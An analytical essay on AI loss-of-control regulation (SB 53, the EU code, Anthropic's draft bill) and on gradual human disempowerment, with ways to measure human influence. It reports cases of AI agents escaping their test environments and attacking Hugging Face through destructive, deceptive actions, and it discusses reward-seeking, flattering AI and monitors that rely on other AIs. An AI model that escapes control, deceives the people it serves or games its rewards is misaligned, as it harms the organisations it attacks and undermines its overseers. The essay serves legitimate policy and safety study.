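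A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Deception and power-seeking are among the possible causes it mentions. This requirement fits Christiano's influence-seeker much better than a threshold of deaths or damage does, because developers have to look for the disposition itself. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

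The United States has no equivalent federal law. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026) reports that by early October 2026, companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump had laid out. Some members of Congress favour banning or pausing AI development, but the dispute over evaluators and blocking powers has centred on more modest bills.

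One of these is a draft that Anthropic circulated privately and Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine both a company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found one of the listed types of imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

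The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A federal judge would make the decision, and the law would override some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting, according to the cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

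Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

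The requirement that a risk be imminent is poorly suited to slow failure. An influence-seeking system would pose no imminent danger in the years when it was easiest to remove, and it might be too late to switch the system off by the time a court could see a catastrophe coming. There is still a reasonable case for a high threshold, since a government that could block any model on suspicion might misuse the power or act on poor evidence.

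### What the rules caught and missed in 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), says that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it, days later. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

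SB 53's incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which the state said fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hundreds of agents had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's servers, but nobody had died or been injured. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

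This gap matters especially for slow failure. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of medium-sized warning that Christiano feared the world might not get, and the public heard about it because the victim noticed and OpenAI chose to publish. Other cases emerged later, when OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. A law that requires reports only after an injury could miss nearly all of these cases.

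SB 53's rules on developer conduct may have worked somewhat better. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to publish risk assessments that covered loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had put its commitments in writing. The accusation remains unproven, and a published assessment might not have prevented the July attack.

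On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are far older and broader than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed his investigation. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

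Bonta's suit also concerns how OpenAI monitored its agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain the models through written instructions (cited in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A legal duty to monitor would therefore probably mean, in practice, having one AI system watch another.

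The EU's response has been slower but rests on its AI law. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far only sent the requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

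The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some legal experts doubted that the Act covered such failures. If those experts are right, the EU's rules have the opposite weakness to California's. They can cover a loss of control that injures nobody, but perhaps only after the developer has put the model on the market.

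None of these cases shows that the agents were seeking power. The complaint describes models taking destructive and deceptive actions to complete their assigned tasks, which reward-seeking or plain persistence could also explain. The motive makes little difference to most of the rules. For example, a duty to report a loss of control applies regardless.

### What the rules count

The rules track what a model can do, what it does and how its developer behaves. Incentive-driven drift could occur even when all of these checks are passed. For example, a ministry could replace 20,000 officials with obedient AI agents that disclose everything and stop when told to, while the developer fully follows its safety framework.

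Capability tests would record part of this. A model that can do an official's job would score highly on tests of office work. The developer might list such work among the model's intended uses, and would use the score in advertising. But only results on weapons, hacking and escape from control matter under these rules, so a high score for drafting regulations would not require anyone to act.

Behavioural tests would find nothing wrong, because the agents do what the ministry wants. The harm would not count under SB 53 either. The officials lose $1.2 billion a year in pay, which exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold, but lost wages are not property damage, and the losses come from thousands of separate staffing decisions rather than a single incident. According to the committee analysis, the law also excludes falls in share value from property damage and lawful federal government activity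 from catastrophic risk. If the ministry were a US federal department, the second exclusion would probably be enough to put the harm outside the law.

The influence-seeking version of the coffee importer's agent might also escape notice. It injures nobody, and it mainly deceives the purchasing director, whereas SB 53's deception clause covers models that deceive their developers. California's incident rules suit a sudden catastrophe better than either kind of slow failure. A developer that followed the EU's code would at least have to test for influence-seeking before release.

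Rules on developer conduct also fail to cover the ministry, for a different reason. They apply to the company that built the model, but the ministry decided to replace the officials. The developer has not lied or broken any promises, so a whistleblower there would have nothing to disclose. A ministry official who reported the replacements would be reporting a lawful decision that the minister had already announced.

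Two provisions do come close to covering such effects. One is SB 53's quarterly assessment of internal use. AI developers are also institutions handing work to AI, and Singer and colleagues list the full automation of AI research among the problems California will have to address next. Regulators could learn from the assessments how far this automation has gone inside the companies where it may matter most. But the assessments need only address catastrophic risk, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to them, so the public would learn little about how much human judgement remained.

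The other is the EU Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". The Commission could in principle read this to include a state that no longer needs its citizens' work. The risk must also arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models, and drift arguably does, since weaker models could not replace officials. But the duty to assess and reduce the risk would still fall on the developer, which doesn't decide how many officials a ministry employs. Legal duties to keep a human decision-maker address that choice more directly, because they can bind the organisation that uses the AI.

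## Would aligned AI stop the drift?

If aligned AI prevented the drift, duties to keep a human decision-maker would matter much less. The alignment agenda (oversight, honesty training, detection and supporting rules) would then cover both kinds of slow failure. Little need would remain for the drift agenda, which consists of tracking human influence, redesigning institutions, securing a role for people and restraining races to automate.

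Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, came close to this view in 2025, in rough notes written after a couple of days with *Gradual Disempowerment*. Several of the paper's co-authors replied, disagreeing with him about how competition works, who really runs large institutions, and what "aligned" means.

### How obedient systems could add up to drift

Kulveit and colleagues argue that drift can occur with obedient AI because each instruction concerns a local goal, such as cheaper coffee or faster permits. Nobody tells a system to keep people earning wages or to keep ministers dependent on taxpayers.

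People also cannot rely on one part of society to correct another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to sway the governments and public opinion that might have restrained it.

Großmann (2026) argues more generally, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, that aligning each system does not align the group, and aligning the group does not align the institutions around it. One of his examples is predictive policing, in which software sends more officers to an area, the officers record more crime there, and the software then sends even more officers. This loop can run out of control even if the officers record crime accurately wherever they go.

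Some experimental evidence supports the first step, from single systems to groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks set in an AI consultancy and an AI software company. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following the ethical principles their models had learned in training. Agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. But the individual agents weren't perfectly aligned to begin with, and lapses within one team don't show that a whole society would stop needing people.

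### Owners, taxpayers, audiences and leaders

Davidson accepted that people would stop earning wages. But some people own shares, land and other capital, and if AI systems earn nothing, the income from their work goes to those owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition would push the wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because companies can make more chips quickly. The systems would then have little left to save. Owners could also ask a capable AI to invest for them, so they would not have to understand the new economy.

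Kulveit replied that ownership may give people less control than it seems to. Investors would struggle to hold a share of everything while the whole economy was changing, and their property rights depend on a state that enforces them. An institution can also collect money in someone's name and give that person little say over it, as His Majesty's Revenue and Customs does with the King. Another reply pointed out that workers who lose their savings can live on their wages, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

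These replies explain how owners could fall behind, but not why AI systems would benefit. The same exchange mentioned the laws that kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in the leading AI companies. Such laws would probably exclude AI systems too, and favour the few investors who qualify.

People without capital would need another income. Davidson suggested that governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues had argued that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. If citizens live on government payments, the government gains leverage over them just as its reasons to serve them weaken. Davidson's notes contain a partial answer, which is to give everyone a sum to invest and require them to live on the returns. Their income would then not depend on yearly political decisions, although a government that could ignore its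 citizens could still confiscate the investments.

A similar question is whether people would stay in charge of culture. Davidson granted that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but he expected people to keep shaping culture as customers for as long as they have most of the money. He thought those who fell for harmful products would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit objected that culture largely determines what customers want. He said people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power run anonymous Twitter accounts that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States, including what some very rich users think.

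One commenter argued for Davidson's side with a historical example. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because he was far wittier than the few humorists who supported it. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people could choose entertaining work that also serves their interests, even if most of the money goes into work that doesn't. This assumes they can tell the two apart, and the success of clickbait gives some reason to doubt that they can.

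Davidson found it hardest to see how heads of government and the bosses of leading AI companies would lose power. Davidson argued that there are only dozens of them, that they have strong reasons to stay in control, and that aligned AI could help them reach agreements and warn them of disaster. Kulveit answered that leaders often serve the institution they nominally lead. The King, for example, decides very little of what British officials do in his name. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the government as an institution, its leaders may approve decisions they did not make. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why leaders would not see the problem coming and change the systems' goals.

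Historical examples support both sides. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that England's aristocrats owned the land and held the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. One commenter pointed out, however, that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and James II was deposed, and that later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is closer to the traditional picture of AI catastrophe than to slow drift.

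### The price of staying in charge

Leaders who want to keep control might still lose to rivals who care less about it. David Krueger, also a co-author, imagined two competing teams of people and AI. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but requires that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Krueger expected Team A to win but its people to lose control.

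Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the paper with its co-authors, thought that solving alignment would remove nearly all of Team B's disadvantage and give it an almost even chance. He argued that its AI could compete just as Team A's does, and defer to people only about how the resources are eventually used. Keeping people alive would be cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth today costs about 1% of the world's output. Another participant replied that feeding people is a minimal standard, and that living as comfortably as people do now would take far more.

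If alignment is unsolved, Team B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposed that Team B might start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that it spends one month on safety work with a 50% chance of success. It must therefore start more than a month ahead, and its chance of winning with AI it can trust is:

(3 − 1) / 6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of its chance when alignment is solved. The numbers are only illustrative. Greenblatt treated the month as time that a careful team loses once. Krueger expected the loss to recur, because good evidence that a system is safe will remain expensive even after developers know how to build a safe one, and firms that skip the evidence will get ahead. If Krueger is right, even a small disadvantage could eventually drive careful firms out of business.

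Duvenaud was less certain. He accepted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, but thought the answer depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. Rival governments in an arms race might send AI diplomats who negotiate a peace. Or the diplomats might compete to commit to threats first, leaving no room for a settlement.

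### Aligned to whom?

Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Davidson claimed that the convincing versions of drift either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a few people. Kulveit rejected this if "aligned" means a system does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wishes without doing anything terrible. He accepted it if "aligned" means a system does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

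In the ministry that replaces 20,000 officials, an agent that obeys the minister would draft the redundancy notices. One that served humanity would consider what happens once the state no longer needs its citizens' work, and might advise against the plan or refuse to help. A minister under pressure to cut costs has little reason to buy an agent that might refuse. Oversight and audits mostly check whether a system deceives or disobeys the people it works for, so the alignment agenda could succeed completely and still produce an agent that simply obeys the minister.

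But agreeing on a definition would not end the argument. Davidson replied that even if AI were aligned only in the narrower sense, he would worry much less about drift than about power-seeking AI. People with wealth or office could still direct such AI to protect their interests.

The broader sense has its own difficulties. Großmann argues that human values don't provide a single fixed target, because people disagree and change their minds, sometimes under the influence of the systems they are judging. For example, widespread use of AI could make people more willing to let it make decisions. A system that faithfully followed public opinion might then speed up the drift.

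Duvenaud also expects a struggle over what AI should be aligned to. He imagines a government AI whose principles emerge from a dispute between people who want it to care about world peace and people who want it to put their own country first. Factions keep editing the principles until the system mainly promotes the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised. He therefore suggests that the misalignment of civilisation may be a "second alignment problem".

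### Power in a few hands

Davidson could construct coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment. He guessed that such scenarios were ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He called his notes very rough and did not derive the figure from a model, so it is best read as a sign of his doubt.

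Power concentration means that a few people, rather than AI systems, hold the influence that others have lost. It does not require a coup. Davidson agreed that owners and officials might simply let competition strip everyone else of influence. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that such gradual processes deserve attention alongside deliberate grabs for power. The essay *Extreme power concentration* begins by supposing that AI reliably does what its operators want. It warns of states that do not answer to their citizens and are more stable and totalitarian than any before them.

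Alignment with operators does nothing to prevent this and may make it easier, because an obedient AI soldier will not refuse an order as a human soldier might. So even if Davidson is right that alignment would preserve some people's power, most people would still need the drift agenda. The importer's former buyers own little capital, and they have lost their influence whether it went to the owner or to her agents. Who gained it matters more for the remedy, because a few identifiable people could choose to share power again, though they would also have a strong interest in keeping it.

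### Drift with partly aligned AI

Davidson also made the best case he could for the view he doubted. In it, AI systems don't seek power, but they don't fully serve their users either. About 20 leading companies in several rival blocs develop them, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt and sell them. Whoever hands over the most to these systems gains an advantage.

Culture then changes to justify the handover. People say that an AI is entitled to use some resources for its own purposes, or that they don't care what happens in 20 years. They prefer products that play down the danger, and developers stop offering products that make the industry look bad. A minority sees what is happening, but its members use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI systems that give the user a tiny benefit and divert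 more than 99% of the value to the systems' own ends.

Leaders fail to stop this partly because they cannot check one another's systems. Before trusting a promise from a rival's AI, a country would want its own AI to inspect the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse because the inspecting AI might leak its secrets.

The main difficulty, which Davidson raised himself, is that people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment if the systems are not working against them. Over several years, the systems ought to find a solution. He suggested they might still fail, for instance because alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable or because too few people pay for the research. He judged the scenario coherent but thought such large changes unlikely.

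Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in o3, which is a plausible example of the fault this scenario requires, since a system can pursue good scores without seeking power. Better graders and training would help, and so would weaker competition, because firms in this scenario gain by using systems they know to be faulty.

Davidson then tried to construct a version of the scenario in which alignment is solved. Companies would be able to build truthful AI but would sell flattering AI because customers and governments prefer it, and the few people who insisted on the truth would control less than 1% of the world's wealth. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But he doubted that honesty would be such a large disadvantage in the market, since AI has to be accurate wherever customers can check it.

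### Would people let it happen?

Davidson and co-authors concentrated on leaders and competition and said less about public resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August critique of gradual scenarios, argues that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his view, they include the feedback that makes each problem worse but omit the feedback that would slow it down. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers more recently went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations.

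He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy could each produce a different outcome from the looser American approach, which makes a single global outcome less likely. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, possibly before the technology arrives. Such a break could redirect or stop AI development.

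This is a fair criticism of any story in which nobody objects, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest. They expect states to contain it with AI surveillance and policing. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed. Aligned AI would not necessarily help the protesters, since the police would have it too. Resistance probably has its best chance early, while states still need workers and soldiers.

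### Which agenda has work to do

AI may or may not be aligned to its operator, and competitive pressure may be strong or weak, so there are four situations to consider. The most hopeful is aligned AI under weak pressure. People could then take their time, and might reasonably hand over many decisions to AI. Davidson thought that refusing to rely on aligned AI could be a grave mistake, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

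Even in this situation, operators could use obedient AI to gather power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also argues that a single AI with a correctly specified concern for human welfare could produce the same outcome as gradual disempowerment, without any competition. Its objective would give so little weight to people's ability to overrule it that taking over their decisions would be the rational strategy.

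The most dangerous situation combines misaligned AI with strong pressure. Krueger's main worry was that developers might learn how to align AI but still build misaligned systems, because aligned ones cost more or perform worse.

| | Weak competitive pressure | Strong competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **AI aligned to its operator** | Mainly the drift agenda, at a manageable pace: keep operators answerable to others and preserve people's ability to overrule AI. The alignment agenda keeps checking that systems stay aligned. | Mainly the drift agenda, urgently: restrain races to automate and protect the influence of people who own little. The alignment agenda can help by making proof of safety cheaper. |
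| **AI not aligned to its operator** | Mainly the alignment agenda: developers have time to find faults and hold systems back. The drift agenda helps by keeping people who can notice faults and take over the work. | Both agendas: developers need better tests and training, and they need relief from competition before they can afford to act on the results. |

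## How can remaining human influence be measured?

To detect drift in the ministry that replaced its 20,000 officials, somebody would have to study the ministry itself and measure how much its remaining people still decide.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators of human influence in the economy, culture and the state. Governments already publish a few of these as official statistics, but others depend on records that companies don't publish, and some have no agreed definition. The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) noted that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the loss of human agency.

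### The labour share

The labour share has the longest record of these indicators. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This could be an early sign of drift, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

Part of the difficulty is that sources define workers' share of income differently. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower Commerce Department figure for the same quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% comes from a third data set. The Bureau divides pay by the output of businesses outside farming, while the Commerce Department divides it by the income of the whole economy. Statisticians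 must also decide how much of a self-employed café owner's income is pay for her work and how much is profit. Comparing the 60% with the 49.6% would therefore wrongly suggest that workers' share had collapsed.

The decline also began before the technology existed. According to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, the share was 65% in the early 1950s and 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Companies could not lease AI purchasing agents for most of that time, so other causes must account for a good part of the decline.

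In the latest figures, for the year to the third quarter of 2026, output grew by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.2%, so employers wanted about as much of people's time as before. Full incentive-driven drift would eventually require them to want much less. Output per hour rose 2.4%, but pay per hour rose only 0.7% after inflation, and profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7%. AI may have raised output or weakened workers' bargaining position, but the labour share alone cannot separate those effects from an ordinary rise in profits.

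The share could also stay high while most people lost influence, for example if a few engineers and executives earned enormous salaries, or if a law required that people be paid to sit beside machines. Early estimates are also unreliable. The Bureau raised its estimate of the quarter's productivity growth from 3.6% in the preliminary release to 4.9% in the revised one. Such revisions would matter to any government that tied taxes or rules to these figures.

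### Who directs the money

Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure the AI share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. When the coffee importer's agent negotiates a cheaper contract, the saving appears as the importer's profit. To calculate the AI share, a statistician would have to decide how much of that profit to attribute to the agent and how much to the one buyer who still works with it. The result would depend heavily on the convention chosen.

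Two of their other proposals, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI spends without supervision, come closer to measuring influence. A company could calculate its unsupervised spending from its own approval records, but it has little reason to publish the result. Public statistics mostly measure adoption. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which argues that no single series can capture the change, cites Eurostat figures showing that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. In those figures, an enterprise that uses a chatbot to translate menus counts the same as one that lets an agent sign its contracts.

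The last economic proposal is to compare wealth in AI-heavy industries with wealth in industries that rely on people. Share prices and company accounts provide some of the data, but they give little information about who benefits, since a rich AI industry might belong to millions of pension savers or to one family.

A hypothetical economy shows how far such figures can diverge. It produces 100 units of output, with 60 going to wages and 40 to the owners of capital, and people decide how to spend all of it. AI then raises output to 300 units, but wages fall to 30, leaving 270 in capital income. People still own all the capital, but AI systems decide without review how to spend 80% of the capital income (216 units).

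| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Capital income | 40 | 270 |
| Spending that AI directs without review | 0 | 216 |
| Spending that people direct | 100 | 84 |
| Share of capital that people own | 100% | 100% |
| Share of income that people earn as wages | 60% | 10% |
| Share of spending that people direct | 100% | 28% |

After the change, people own 100% of the capital, earn 10% of income as wages and direct 28% of spending. The figures disagree because they count different things. Ownership is a legal claim to income. The labour share reflects how much the economy pays for people's work, and the share of spending reflects who chooses what the economy buys. If people own all the capital and spend their own wages, then:

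share of spending that people direct = 1 − (share of capital income that AI directs) × (1 − labour share)

In this example, people direct 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, or 28%, of spending. If the labour share had stayed at 60%, the same amount of delegation would have left them directing 68%. So the labour share matters even to someone who cares only about control, because people mostly spend their wages themselves.

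A government deciding whether to spread ownership more widely would start with the 100% ownership figure, but it would also need to know which people own the capital, because the figure would be the same if one family owned everything. The 10% figure is more useful for decisions about livelihoods or about a state's reliance on wage taxes. The 28% figure is relevant to rules about review, such as which purchases need a human signature and how much an agent may spend without one.

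The example also bears on the dispute between Davidson and Kulveit over whether owners keep control. If Davidson is right, owners who disliked the AI's purchases would take the decisions back, and the 28% would reflect little more than convenience. Kulveit would expect many of them to be unable to. None of the percentages settles this. Having some owners try to redirect the 216, and measuring how much of it moved, would be more informative.

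### How much people delegate

The most detailed public data on delegation come from the AI company Anthropic, whose Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The reports rely on software that classifies conversations while protecting users' privacy. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) covers a million conversations on the Claude website and a million records of businesses using Claude through their own software. The share of tasks that users simply told Claude to complete rose from 27% to 39% in eight months.

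That year, Anthropic classified 77% of business uses as automation, compared with about 50% on the website. But in February 2026, collaboration rose slightly in both business and website use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rates the autonomy that users give Claude from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Building a website scores higher than translating a document because it leaves many choices open, whereas the original text largely determines the translation. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work alone for hours, scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in Anthropic's chat and office products.

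About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of work. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in the chat and office products, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A gap of 0.26 points remained among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate, apart from model capability.

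These figures describe one company's customers. Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Roughly 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Users who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and they reported learning at the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill.

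An autonomy score also describes the task, not the power that goes with it. Answering a question counts as low autonomy, so an official who asked Claude whether to refuse an asylum claim and followed its answer could get a lower score than a teenager who let it design a game.

### Influence on what people believe and value

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content people create, how many people have relationships with AI and how deep those relationships are, and how the spread of ideas is changing. They also want tests of how well models can write persuasively, move people emotionally or invent ideologies. Content counts depend on reliable labels, but a novel whose author used a model only to correct commas could be labeled as either human or AI work. Persuasion tests measure a model's capability, which may differ greatly from the influence it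 has had on people.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment enters through culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If so, cultural indicators might give the earliest warning. But nobody has the long time series needed to check this theory about the order of events.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured influence on individual users more directly. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

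Transcripts rarely reveal what somebody truly values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's potential to have one of these effects as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation in which the model confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A conversation is also rated severe if the user routinely leaves moral judgement to the model or has it make many decisions in different parts of life.

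The sample contained 1.5 million conversations on the Claude website from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

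Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, a user had acted in a way that seemed not to fit their values, for example by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets taking a model's advice may never return to say so.

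These rates are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The rates are also rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The larger model's rating fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a random guess would do so at least half the time. A moderate case that the model rated as severe would also count as agreement, and severe cases are rare enough for such errors to matter.

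To look for a trend, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

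Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. User satisfaction would therefore be a poor measure of human influence, and training models on such ratings might make the problem worse. However, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, then selected the answers that scored best with a model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The rate of disempowering answers did not change much.

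The study covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A former coffee buyer could leave every conversation well informed and true to her values, yet have no wage and no say in how the importer is run.

### Counting votes in the state

Kulveit and colleagues suggest three political indicators: the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how far democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Anyone can count the words and cross-references in published laws, but long statutes often come from political bargaining, and an AI system might draft a short law whose effects nobody understands.

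Governments sometimes announce that a court or ministry uses AI, but this doesn't show how often officials reject the AI's advice, and security services are likely to disclose the least. Researchers can compare what voters want with what legislatures pass, but the comparison is much less meaningful if AI-made media shape what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where influence over the economy becomes influence over the state.

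Moon and Boudreaux offer a more general measure from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else prefers, and it is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

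Suppose five officials approve building permits by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are ten possible coalitions, all human. If the ministry gives two of the seats to AI agents, only one of the ten coalitions is still all human. If the agents get a third seat, no all-human coalition is left and the agents can outvote the officials. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. If the ministry instead abolished two seats, every coalition would still be all human but fewer people would take part, which they call human disenfranchisement.

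Humans can also lose influence through agenda control, which is harder to detect. For example, five officials might keep their seats while an AI system chooses which 20 of 400 applications they see. Counting the seats humans hold would not reveal this loss of influence. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux said that people would not even know about the options an AI had left out. An auditor would need a record of the 380 discarded applications.

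In the model, the loss of agency ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. That coalition could in principle be one human dictator, so telling concentrated human power from rule by AI requires checking who belongs to it. Real institutions are also harder to describe than committees, because power rarely matches formal votes. Boudreaux suggests more practical signs: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

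### Help or replacement?

None of these signs is enough to show whether delegation has helped people or displaced them, and Kulveit and colleagues leave that question open. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action. The passenger gives up some control but still chooses the destination. Sharma and colleagues similarly don't treat a lost skill as disempowering in itself. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS.

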